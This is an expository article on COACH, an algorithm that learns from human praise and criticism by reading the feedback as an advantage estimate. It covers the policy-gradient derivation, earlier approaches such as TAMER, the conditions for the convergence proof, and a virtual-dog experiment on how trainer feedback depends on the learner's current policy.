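# COACH: learning from human feedback read as an estimate of the advantage

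## What does it mean to train an agent with praise and criticism?

Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH, is an algorithm that lets a person train a robot or simulated agent by watching it act and sending it positive and negative signals. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* and tested it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds the robot took one of five actions: forward, backward, turn clockwise, turn counterclockwise, or nothing. The trainer, one of the co-authors, used a Nintendo Wii controller that could send +1, +4 or −1. To teach the robot to follow a pink ball, a trainer presses plus when it heads for the ball and minus when it veers away, until it goes to the ball without feedback.

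Nobody has to write a program that defines "following" or steer the agent. Animal trainers work in much the same way, and MacGlashan and colleagues cite animals that guide the blind or locate mines in the ocean as proof that signals as simple as praise and criticism can teach complicated behaviour.

A press of the button is only a number, though, and whoever designs the learning algorithm has to decide what the number measures. In COACH it stands for how much better or worse the action was than what the agent would usually do. Earlier designers had read it differently, and their readings ran into trouble that COACH was meant to avoid. (A different algorithm, COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans, shares the acronym; there, as Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, describe, the trainer signals the direction in which the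 action should change.)

### Some reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent, the program that makes the decisions, learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. The task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, R, \gamma \rangle$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions; $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$; $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that step; and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information about the past that is relevant to what happens next. The TurtleBot's camera image does not quite meet this condition, because a ball just outside the frame still affects what the robot will see after its next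 turn.

The agent's policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. The $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers that learning changes. On the robot, MacGlashan and colleagues used a softmax policy, which computes a preference $h_\theta(s,a)$ for each action (mostly a weighted sum of image features) and turns the preferences into probabilities:

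$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{h_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{h_\theta(s,b)}}$$

Two actions with preferences 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 73% and 27%. Raising one preference lowers the probability of every other action, but no probability reaches zero, so the agent still tries every action occasionally.

The return is the discounted sum of reward from time $t$ onward, and the agent's aim is to make it as large as possible on average:

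$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that comes ten steps later than another counts for about 35% as much. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts.

Three quantities describe how good things look under a given policy. The state value is the expected return from a state when the agent follows its policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

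The action value is the expected return when the agent first takes a particular action and follows its policy after that:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$$

The advantage is the difference between them:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose that in some state driving forward is worth 10 and turning is worth 4, and that the policy drives forward a quarter of the time and turns otherwise. The state is then worth $0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times 4 = 5.5$. An advantage compares an action with the agent's usual behavior, so driving forward has an advantage of +4.5 and turning has an advantage of −1.5. Weighted by how often the agent takes each action, the advantages always average to zero.

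A policy-gradient method improves the policy by moving $\theta$ a little in the direction that raises expected return fastest, which the agent can estimate from its own experience. After each action, the method computes the change in $\theta$ that would make that action more likely and scales it by how good the action was. Either the action value or the advantage can be used as this measure, and both give the right direction on average, but the advantage gives steadier updates. If every action in a state is worth between 90 and 100, weighting by action value makes whichever action the agent takes more likely, and the better actions gain on the others only over many visits, whereas weighting by advantage makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely from the start. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, also say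 that the advantage reduces the variance of the update.

The agent does not know its advantages, so it needs a way to estimate them. Actor-critic methods learn an estimate alongside the policy. The actor is the policy; the critic is a running estimate of $V^\pi$. After each step the method compares what the critic predicted with what happened, and the gap is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

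The first two terms of the TD error are the reward received and the discounted value of the next state. Averaged over the possible next states, their sum equals $Q^\pi(s_t, a_t)$, and subtracting $V(s_t)$ leaves the advantage. A single TD error is a noisy estimate of the advantage because the agent reaches only one next state. The average is exactly right only if the critic's $V$ is the true value under the current policy, which it is not early in training. COACH keeps the actor and replaces the critic with the trainer.

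### Feedback read as reward

All of this assumes a reward function, but a trainer with a controller supplies only feedback, a number $f$ that arrives now and then. In MacGlashan and colleagues' setup, the trainer has a target policy in mind, and the agent has to learn it from the feedback. The most direct solution is to treat $f$ as $r$ and run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. This sometimes works. Other researchers have used it to shape the control of a prosthetic arm and to teach a program in an online chat room how to behave from the feedback of many users.

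This approach is also appealing because, if the agent looks far ahead, the trainer does not have to judge every step. The trainer can use feedback to mark the goal and leave the agent to find a route, perhaps a better one than the trainer knows. If something later blocks that route, the agent can still pursue the same goal. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, acknowledge these benefits and then explain why the approach tends to fail.

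Knox and Stone studied episodic tasks with a goal, where both the attempt and the feedback end when the agent reaches the goal. People praise more than they criticise. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 people gave more positive than negative signals in the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst. Knox and Stone checked the logs of 46 people from their own previous experiments and found that 45 had given more praise than criticism in total, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of these people were training Tetris agents that could not clear ten lines a game.

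Now suppose that the agent can walk in a circle and collect slightly more praise than criticism on each lap. With $\gamma = 1$, circling forever has an infinite return, which exceeds the return from reaching the goal however large the bonus at the end, so the policy that maximises return never finishes the task. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem, and MacGlashan and colleagues use the term positive reward cycles.

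Discounting a little does not necessarily help. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a loop that brings in 0.5 per step on average has a return of $0.5 / (1 - 0.99) = 50$, while a 19-step path to the goal with +1 for every step has a return of only about 17. To give the path a higher return than the loop, the trainer would have to add a bonus of about 40 on arrival, and someone who is just pressing plus for good steps would have no obvious reason to do so. The trainer could instead criticise enough that no loop has a positive total, but Knox and Stone suspect that this would be "severely unnatural".

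In the first of two tests of the idea, the researchers took models of the feedback that 19 people had given on mountain car, a simulated task in which a car has to accelerate back and forth across two hills to reach the top of one. They used each model as the reward function for a new agent. At $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models produced the worst possible score, meaning the agent never reached the top within the 400-step limit. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 models produced that score. The researchers watched five of the agents trained at $\gamma = 1$, and all five were going round in loops. With every model, the agent also received more predicted feedback per episode at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$, so the agents had become better at getting praise but worse at the task.

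Knox and Stone acknowledge a weakness in this test. The 19 people had been training an agent that acted only on immediate feedback, and trainers may well adjust to the learner in front of them. In the second test, 42 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, trained a simulated robot in a 30-cell maze, and the robot learned during the session with one of five discount factors. Success fell as $\gamma$ rose. The number of agents that reached the goal the maximum five times differed clearly between $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$ ($p = 0.0006$), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily have been chance ($p = 0.44$). With seven to ten people in each group, I would not rely on the exact shape of the decline. Trainers did try to adapt, and one in the $\gamma = 0.9$ group reported that only the punishment key worked. Even so, the feedback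 of 35 of the 42 contained at least one loop with a positive total.

Researchers had in effect already been working around the problem. Most earlier systems that learned from human feedback used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, which is low for the field. The prosthetic arm used 0.99, but its time steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so feedback one second ahead was still discounted to about 13% of its full value.

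In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) separated the effect of treating feedback as reward from the effect of the goal cutting the feedback off. They changed the maze so that, as far as the agent could tell, reaching the goal simply carried it back to the start with its return still accumulating. The path through the goal then became another loop, one that trainers praise, and agents learned the task well even at $\gamma = 0.99$. But the failure returned when the agents could no longer plan over the whole maze and mostly updated their estimates for nearby states, as agents in larger tasks generally must. Treating feedback as reward can therefore work, but whether it does depends on details of the task and the algorithm that the trainer cannot see.

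### TAMER

The most drastic way to avoid the loop is to set $\gamma = 0$, as Knox and Stone (2009) had already done with TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), described in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. They reasoned that an attentive person has already considered an action's long-term effects before pressing the button, so the agent doesn't need to add up future feedback. Learning then becomes a regression problem, in which TAMER trains a model $\hat{H}(s,a)$ to predict the trainer's feedback for each action in each state. When feedback arrives, TAMER adjusts the model to reduce the error in its prediction for the action just taken. If none arrives, it leaves the model unchanged, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention. It then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. Looping has no special advantage for this agent,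 because it never adds up the praise from successive laps.

TAMER assumes that the trainer's response to a given action in a given state does not depend on the agent's current policy. Otherwise the regression would have no fixed target. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, two later methods, SABL and Policy Shaping, make the same assumption, although they read feedback as evidence about which policy the trainer has in mind. Knox and Stone themselves had doubts about the assumption. They thought trainers probably raise their standards as the agent improves, called the feedback function a "moving target", and chose a learning method that updates in small steps so that the model could follow it. They had not tested this conjecture. If it is right, a trainer may praise a clumsy turn early in a session and scold the same turn ten minutes later, and no single value of $\hat{H}(s,a)$ fits both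 responses.

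## Why read a trainer's signal as an advantage, and what learning rule follows?

MacGlashan and colleagues supposed that a trainer who praises a clumsy turn and scolds the same turn ten minutes later is sincere both times. In their view, the trainer compares each action with what the agent usually does, and after ten minutes of training the agent usually does something better. An action's advantage measures how much better or worse it is than the agent's usual behavior, so COACH treats each signal as an estimate of the action's advantage under the agent's current policy.

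COACH reads a trainer's feedback as an estimate of the advantage for two reasons. In an experiment with a virtual dog, people judged the same step differently depending on how the dog had behaved before. Feedback that follows the advantage also reproduces three things that animal trainers do on purpose.

### What animal trainers do

All three practices come from behaviour analysis, the field of psychology behind much professional animal training, and MacGlashan and colleagues cite a textbook by Raymond Miltenberger for them. With diminishing returns, the trainer praises a good action less and less as the learner adopts it. With differential feedback, a bigger improvement or a bigger lapse gets a stronger signal. With policy shaping, the trainer praises an action that is still wrong but better than what came before, and criticises the same action once the learner has improved. (The learning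 algorithm called Policy Shaping has nothing to do with this practice.)

Shaping is the best known of these. The psychologist B. F. Skinner taught pigeons to peck at a spot by feeding a bird when it turned slightly towards the spot, then only when it moved closer, and finally only when its beak touched the spot. *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior* gives the example of a dog that has to roll, then fetch, then sit. The trainer reinforces rolling until the dog rolls consistently, then stops reinforcing rolling alone and reinforces fetching after a roll. An untrained dog would almost never go through the whole sequence by chance, so a trainer who waited for it would rarely have anything to reinforce.

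Each practice makes the trainer's job easier, which is why MacGlashan and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could learn from all of them. Diminishing returns lets the trainer do less as the session goes on, and nobody has to announce that training is over and use has begun. Differential feedback shows which behaviour matters most. Policy shaping gives the learner something to improve at every stage, even when there are too many policies to search.

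Some numbers help to show how the advantage fits. Suppose that a robot in front of a ball can turn away, wait or drive forward, and that these actions have values of 0, 1 and 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the robot never comes back to this state, so that changing what it does here does not change what any of the actions is worth. Early in training, the robot turns away 80% of the time and does each of the other two things 10% of the time. The state is then worth $0.8 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.4$. Later on, the robot drives forward 90% of the time and the state is worth 2.75. Subtracting the state value from each action value gives the advantages:

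| Action | Action value | Early probability | Early advantage | Late probability | Late advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn away | 0 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.05 | −2.75 |
| Wait | 1 | 0.1 | +0.6 | 0.05 | −1.75 |
| Drive forward | 3 | 0.1 | +2.6 | 0.9 | +0.25 |

A trainer who follows the advantage praises waiting early in training and criticises it later, even though its consequences stay the same. The feedback changes from praise to criticism when the value of the state rises above 1, the value of waiting. The state's value is exactly 1 when the robot turns away 60% of the time, waits 10% and drives forward 30%.

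Driving forward shows diminishing returns. Its advantage falls from 2.6 to 0.25, and would fall to 0.025 if the robot drove forward 99% of the time and split the rest evenly among the other actions. The same happens to any action the agent adopts, because the state value is the average of the action values weighted by the policy, and it approaches the adopted action's value as the policy puts more weight on that action. Once the policy is optimal, no action has an advantage above zero. Differential feedback also follows from the definition. Early in training, driving forward earns more than four times as much praise as waiting because it is more than four times as large an improvement.

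This argument shows that the advantage is consistent with the three practices, but not that trainers follow it. Suppose a robot turned away 98% of the time and split the rest evenly among its other actions. Turning away would have an advantage of only −0.04, because the robot nearly always does it. A trainer who followed the advantage would hardly react, but a real person might press the minus button repeatedly.

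It is also not obvious what the trainer compares each action with. Poole and Lee describe the sign of the advantage as depending on how the current policy relates to earlier ones, but the definition involves only the current policy. The difference may be small in practice. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer cannot look inside the agent and has to estimate its policy from its actions. If the policy changes slowly, the agent's recent actions are a fair guide to its current policy.

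The signal need not come from a person. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the advantage reading to any training signal measured relative to the learner's current competence, and treats such signals as closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

### Deriving the update

An agent can also use advantages to improve its policy. If it switched, in every state, to the action with the highest advantage, the new policy would be better than the old one unless the old one was already optimal. Policy-gradient methods use advantages to improve the policy in small steps. The COACH update is a policy-gradient step with the trainer's numerical feedback in place of the advantage.

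Let $\rho(\theta)$ be the expected return from the start state when the agent follows $\pi_\theta$. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved what is now the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta \rho = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $d^\pi(s) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$, with later visits discounted. In each state, the inner sum multiplies each action's value by the rate at which that action's probability changes with $\theta$.

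A change in $\theta$ also changes which states the agent reaches, so one might expect a term for that effect, but the formula has none. The reason comes out when we differentiate $V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) Q^\pi(s,a)$ with the product rule:

$$\nabla_\theta V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a) + \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The reward for a step does not depend on $\theta$, so $\nabla_\theta Q^\pi(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \nabla_\theta V^\pi(s')$. The second sum is therefore $\gamma$ times the average of the same gradient one step later. If we keep substituting the equation into itself, we get the first sum at every state the agent can reach, weighted by $\gamma^t$ times the probability of being there after $t$ steps. For each state, these weights add up over all $t$ to $d^\pi(s)$.

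The agent cannot compute this expression directly, because it does not know its action values or how often it will visit each state. But it can estimate the gradient from its own experience. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi$ turns the inner sum into an average over the actions that the agent actually takes:

$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)\right]$$

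The fraction in the middle is the gradient of the logarithm of $\pi$, which statisticians call the score. Dividing by $\pi$ makes up for the fact that the agent samples its usual actions more often. Without the division, an action that the agent took nine times as often would get nine times as many pushes, whatever it was worth. If the agent meets states in the proportions given by $d^\pi$, it will follow the gradient on average by making this change after each action, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate:

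$$\Delta\theta_t = \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, Q^\pi(s_t, a_t)$$

The score has a useful property, which is that in every state it averages to zero:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Subtracting from $Q^\pi(s,a)$ any number $v(s)$ that depends only on the state changes the update by $-\alpha v(s)$ times the score. That change averages to zero over the policy's actions, because their probabilities must sum to 1 and so any changes in them sum to zero. The expected update is therefore the same whether the agent learns from $Q^\pi$, $Q^\pi + 100$, or the advantage, $Q^\pi - V^\pi$.

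COACH puts the feedback in this position:

$$\Delta\theta_t = \alpha\, f_{t+1}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The feedback $f_{t+1}$ has the subscript $t+1$ because it comes after the action. MacGlashan and colleagues require its average to equal $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - v(s_t)$ for some function $v$ of the state. Any single signal can be wrong, as long as the errors average to zero.

To see the update at work, return to the robot and the ball, and give the robot a softmax policy with one adjustable preference for each action, as MacGlashan and colleagues did in their simulations. The score is then easy to write down. For the action that the robot took, it is 1 minus that action's probability, and for every other action it is minus that action's probability. If the robot drives forward under the early policy, the score is (−0.8, −0.1, 0.9), with the actions in the same order as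 before. Multiplying the score by the feedback gives the change in the three preferences, before the learning rate:

| Action taken | Probability | Feedback | Change in preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn away | 0.8 | −0.4 | (−0.08, 0.04, 0.04) |
| Wait | 0.1 | +0.6 | (−0.48, 0.54, −0.06) |
| Drive forward | 0.1 | +2.6 | (−2.08, −0.26, 2.34) |
| Average | | 0 | (−0.32, 0.06, 0.26) |

Each number in the average is the action's probability times its advantage. Early in training, the robot's preference for waiting therefore rises a little, and its preference for driving forward rises much more. Under the late policy, the average change is (−0.1375, −0.0875, 0.225), and the robot starts to unlearn waiting. With a learning rate of 0.05, which MacGlashan and colleagues used in their simulations, a single drive forward with its +2.6 raises the probability of driving forward from 10% to about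 12%.

### How much the offset matters

A trainer's feedback can differ from the strict advantage without changing the average update, if the difference is the same for every action in a state. A trainer who judged the robot against perfect behaviour would send −3, −2 and 0, and would criticise waiting throughout training. Those numbers are the action values minus 3, so the average change under the early policy is still (−0.32, 0.06, 0.26). The average also stays the same if an exasperated trainer takes two points off every signal, or if a generous trainer adds a constant amount of praise. Surplus praise sent Knox and Stone's agents round in circles, but COACH never adds up feedback from one step to the next, so a constant surplus drops out of its average update.

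This somewhat weakens the argument from animal training. If the trainer's signals are finely graded, praise that turns into criticism only changes the offset in the robot example, and the update would go in the same direction without that change. (In longer tasks, the action values change as the agent improves elsewhere, so judging against perfection is no longer equivalent to judging against the current policy.) COACH can handle a practice that causes problems for TAMER, but on average the practice does not help it.

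The change of sign does matter when the trainer has only a few buttons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which adapts COACH to neural networks, feedback can only be −1, 0 or 1, so it gives a direction but not a size. If the trainer sends only the sign of the advantage, the average change under the early policy is (−0.32, 0.16, 0.16), and waiting gets as strong a push as driving forward. A trainer who went on praising both would never teach the robot to prefer one of them. Once the state is worth more than 1, the advantage of waiting turns negative, the trainer starts pressing minus for it, and the robot learns to prefer driving forward.

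The results above concern averages, but the agent learns from single steps, and an offset can make those much noisier. Under the early policy, the per-step change in the preference for driving forward has a standard deviation of 0.69 with advantage feedback, 0.81 with plain action values, and 3.8 if the trainer adds 10 to every action value and sends 10, 11 and 13. Sutton and colleagues noted that the choice of $v$ affects none of their theorems but can change the variance substantially, and they recommended setting $v$ to the best available estimate of $V^\pi$.

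An offset in the feedback may do more than add noise. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compared pairs of offsets, known in the field as baselines, that gave the same variance. The agent chose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. When the lower baseline was subtracted, which amounts to more generous praise, some of the 15 runs settled on the second-best action. With the higher baseline, all 15 settled on the best. In a problem with two actions worth 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of 100 runs got stuck on the worse action, depending on the step size. Whichever action the agent happened to take first became more likely, so the agent repeated it and received more encouragement.

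However, Chung and colleagues proved their results about getting stuck for natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step and pushes rare actions much harder. COACH uses the ordinary gradient, for which they proved a convergence result on the two-action problem. Still, in their experiments with the ordinary gradient, the baseline similarly affected how quickly the agent committed to an action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) adds that subtracting the value function can guarantee that the natural gradient reaches the best policy, and suggests that the slower commitment may matter more than the reduction in noise. A trainer whose praise and criticism roughly balance out, as true advantages do, probably helps the agent more than the policy gradient theorem alone suggests.

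### A person in place of the critic

An ordinary actor-critic method needs its critic only to estimate the advantage. When a trainer supplies that estimate directly, the method doesn't need a critic.

This makes the agent simpler, because it stores no value function. The discount factor $\gamma$ does not appear in the update, so the trainer has to weigh the future against the present, as with TAMER. The agent also avoids the early phase in which an ordinary critic's estimates are mostly wrong, though the trainer's mistakes affect its learning instead. COACH learns only while someone is sending feedback, whereas an ordinary critic can keep producing errors to learn from as long as rewards arrive.

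### What silence does

If the trainer sends nothing, $f$ is zero, so the update is zero and the policy does not change. This fits the advantage reading, because an action has zero advantage when it is as good as what the agent usually does, and a fully learned action is what the agent usually does. The trainer can therefore stop praising a learned action without the agent unlearning it. MacGlashan and colleagues say the advantage model gives zero feedback a meaning "that combats forgetting".

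An agent that treats feedback as reward and counts silence as a reward of zero may abandon a correct action as its trainer gives less feedback. The action used to bring in +1 and now brings in nothing, so its estimated value falls. MacGlashan and colleagues note that researchers teaching a program to behave in an online chat room ran into difficulties as their users' feedback tapered off.

TAMER skips the steps on which the trainer is silent, so silence does not undo what it has learned, but weak praise can. Suppose that after a burst of enthusiastic praise its model predicts feedback of 5 for staying put and 2 for moving forward. If the trainer now gives +1 for staying put, the prediction for that action moves down towards 1. If each signal moves it halfway, three signals of +1 bring it to 1.5, and the robot moves forward instead of staying put. MacGlashan and colleagues deliberately produced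 this kind of unlearning on the TurtleBot. Under COACH, a positive signal for staying put always makes staying put more likely, however weak the signal.

Over many steps, silence does have an effect, because COACH in effect compares the feedback for each action with the average feedback in that state. For the softmax policy, the average change in an action's preference is

$$\pi(a \mid s)\left(f(s,a) - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s) f(s,b)\right)$$

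If the trainer sends +1 whenever the robot drives forward and ignores everything else, the average change under the early policy is (−0.08, −0.01, 0.09). The robot learns nothing on steps without feedback, but each +1 for driving forward also makes turning away and waiting less likely. Skinner trained pigeons in a similar way, withholding food instead of punishing them.

However, learning slows towards the end if the trainer never criticizes. Under the late policy, a trainer who sends only the positive advantages gives +0.25 for driving forward and zero for every other action. The average push towards driving forward is then 0.0225, a tenth of what it would be with the full advantages.

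In *Policy Shaping with Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues had 26 people teach an agent to play a version of Pac-Man and found that they gave no feedback 30% of the time on average. The usefulness of the data depended both on what the researchers told people silence meant and on how the agent interpreted it. COACH always counts silence as zero. This does little harm if the trainer looks away at random 30% of the time, since the average update in a state shrinks by 30% but keeps its direction. It also does little harm if the trainer consistently uses silence to mean "fine" and the minus button for mistakes, because the comparison with the average still ranks the actions correctly. It causes problems when a trainer's silence sometimes means "fine" and sometimes "I give up", because both count as zero.

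## When does the convergence proof hold, and do human trainers meet its conditions?

MacGlashan and colleagues write that if the trainer's feedback equals the action value or the advantage under the agent's current policy, it "follows trivially" from the policy gradient theorem that Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH) converges and locally maximises expected discounted reward. They give no separate proof. The guarantee therefore depends on whether COACH meets the conditions under which Sutton and colleagues proved their results, and one of those conditions concerns the trainer.

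### What has to be true

- In every state, the signals for each action average to $Q^\pi(s,a) - v(s)$, where $\pi$ is the policy the agent is following at that moment. The policy it had ten minutes ago will not do, and neither will the one the trainer hopes for.
- The agent draws its actions at random from that same policy. The update goes wrong if the agent does something else, such as always taking its most probable action.
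- The updates cover states in the proportions $d^\pi$, which discount later visits. COACH counts every visit equally, a flaw that Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, set out to repair.
- The policy is differentiable in $\theta$, and its second derivatives and the task's rewards stay within fixed limits. Softmax policies of the kind MacGlashan and colleagues used pass easily.
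- The learning rate shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the rates would add up to infinity if training never stopped. A rate of $1/k$ at step $k$ qualifies. The constant rate of 0.05 in the 2017 simulations does not.

Sutton and colleagues proved convergence for a procedure in which each step follows the whole gradient, summed over all states and actions, whereas COACH changes the policy after a single action in a single state. A standard result about noisy gradient ascent extends the proof to such updates, but it typically also requires the noise to stay bounded and the squares of the learning rates to have a finite sum. A rate of $1/k$ meets the learning-rate condition. "Trivially" is a fair word for the mathematics, but less fair as a description of the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues ran.

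The TurtleBot sees only part of the room, but a policy that responds only to camera features is still a policy over the room's full states. The gradient formula therefore holds as long as the trainer's feedback reflects the room's actual state. The algorithm searches among the policies that the features allow.

### What the guarantee delivers

When the conditions hold, the gradient of expected return shrinks to zero, so in the limit no small change in $\theta$ gives a first-order improvement. The policy may then be at a local optimum or, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge for their own variant, at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the return is not at a local maximum.

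A local optimum can be a poor one even if the trainer makes no mistakes. Suppose that a robot passes two junctions that look the same to it, so that one probability, $p$, governs how often it goes left at either. Two lefts are worth 10, two rights are worth 6, and one of each is worth nothing. The expected return is

$$10p^2 + 6(1-p)^2$$

which falls until $p$ reaches 37.5% and rises after that. A robot that starts out going left 30% of the time will therefore learn to go right every time and collect 6. A trainer with perfect knowledge of the robot's habits will encourage this at the first junction. Going left there is worth only $0.3 \times 10 = 3$, because the robot will probably spoil it at the next junction, while going right is worth $0.7 \times 6 = 4.2$.

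The theorem also gives no convergence rate, so it does not show how many feedback signals the agent needs. A human trainer can give only a limited number.

The convergence proof also doesn't show that the reward is the right one. The theorem is about a reward, while the trainer has a target policy in mind. For COACH to learn that policy, the policy has to be the best one under the reward that the feedback reflects, and the agent's parameters have to be able to express it. If the trainer misunderstands the task, COACH will learn the trainer's mistaken version of it.

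For any fixed policy, almost any feedback satisfies the condition. We can define the reward as the trainer's feedback minus its average in each state. Future rewards under the current policy then average to zero, so an action's value is just its immediate reward, and the feedback satisfies the condition exactly. Every COACH update therefore improves the policy, on average, under some reward. The convergence proof depends on that reward staying the same as the policy changes. If each new policy brings feedback that fits a different reward, the theorem doesn't rule out the policy cycling.

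So we need to find out whether real trainers' feedback changes with the agent's policy and, if it does, whether it changes in the way a fixed reward would imply.

### The virtual dog

MacGlashan and colleagues addressed the first of these with an experiment on Mechanical Turk. They asked people to train a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on any green squares. They told participants that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them an example of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green. An alright dog went left, then up, then to the goal, avoiding the green but taking longer than necessary. A good dog took the shortest route that avoided the green.

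After every step, the participant set a slider that started in the middle of its scale. Labels along the scale ran from praise and treats to scolding and a mild electric shock, and the researchers coded the answers from −50 to 50, with "Do Nothing" at zero. Each person trained the dog for three walks. The researchers had fixed the dog's route in advance, so it did not learn. On the first two walks, its behavior was bad for one group, alright for another and good for the last. On the third walk, its behavior was alright for everyone.

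The researchers then compared the groups' responses to the first step of the third walk. All three groups saw the same step from the same square, so they should have responded alike if feedback depended only on the state and the action.

| Group | First two walks | Mean response | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | $Z = 1.71$, $p < 0.05$, one-sided |
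| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | $Z = -3.15$, $p < 0.01$, two-sided |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | $Z = -2.33$, $p < 0.05$, one-sided |

The improving group's responses differed from those of each other group ($p < 0.01$ for both comparisons, after correction for multiple tests). The steady and degrading groups did not differ reliably. MacGlashan and colleagues don't say how many people took part, and responses varied a good deal within each group. The evidence is weakest for the claim that people in the improving group gave actual praise, because a $Z$ of 1.71 is barely significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test and would not be significant in a two-sided one. The evidence for a difference between groups is much stronger, and it is enough to contradict the assumption behind TAMER, SABL and Policy Shaping that feedback ignores the learner's current behaviour.

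This comparison between groups is also better evidence than researchers had before. They had often seen trainers give less feedback as a session went on, but the trainers may have been tired. Tiredness does not explain why one group praises a step and another group scolds the same step at the same point in the session.

### Dependence is not equality

The advantage predicts a specific value for the feedback, as well as its dependence on the policy. In the steady group, the dog had always taken this step, and an action that the policy always takes has an advantage of exactly zero. A trainer who followed the advantage would therefore have left the slider in the middle. People instead moved it well into the scolding half, which is the clearest result of the three tests against zero.

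The degrading group doesn't fit well either. A good dog that switches to the alright route has done worse than usual, so the advantage is negative and this group's feedback should have been harsher than the steady group's. Its mean was milder, though the gap could be chance. The improving group's fit is also less clear than it looks. The advantage of one step to the left under the bad policy is calculated as if the dog behaves badly again afterward. If it would wander into the green from there, the step gained nothing. Participants probably took the step as a sign that the dog had changed its whole route.

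People may have scolded the dog because they were comparing it with the dog they wanted, since they had all seen that a better route existed. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) contrasts teachers who use rewards to reinforce behaviour with teachers who use them to tell the learner something. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as indicating that teachers seem to compare the policy they infer with the policy they desire. Two earlier virtual animal-training experiments, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, also favoured treating feedback as a comment on the action over treating it as something to maximise. But a fixed comparison with the ideal dog can't fully explain the scolding, because the improving group had seen the same ideal and was kinder. Another possibility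 is that people in the steady group had already criticised this step twice and were annoyed that the dog had ignored them.

The scolding may not matter for COACH, since taking 18 points off every action in a state leaves its average update unchanged. But each participant judged only one action from the starting square under a given history, so the experiment can't distinguish general sternness from dislike of that particular step. Testing the condition would require showing the same person several actions from one state under one policy and checking whether the differences in feedback match the differences in value. The dog study did not do this, although *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cites it in support of the advantage reading.

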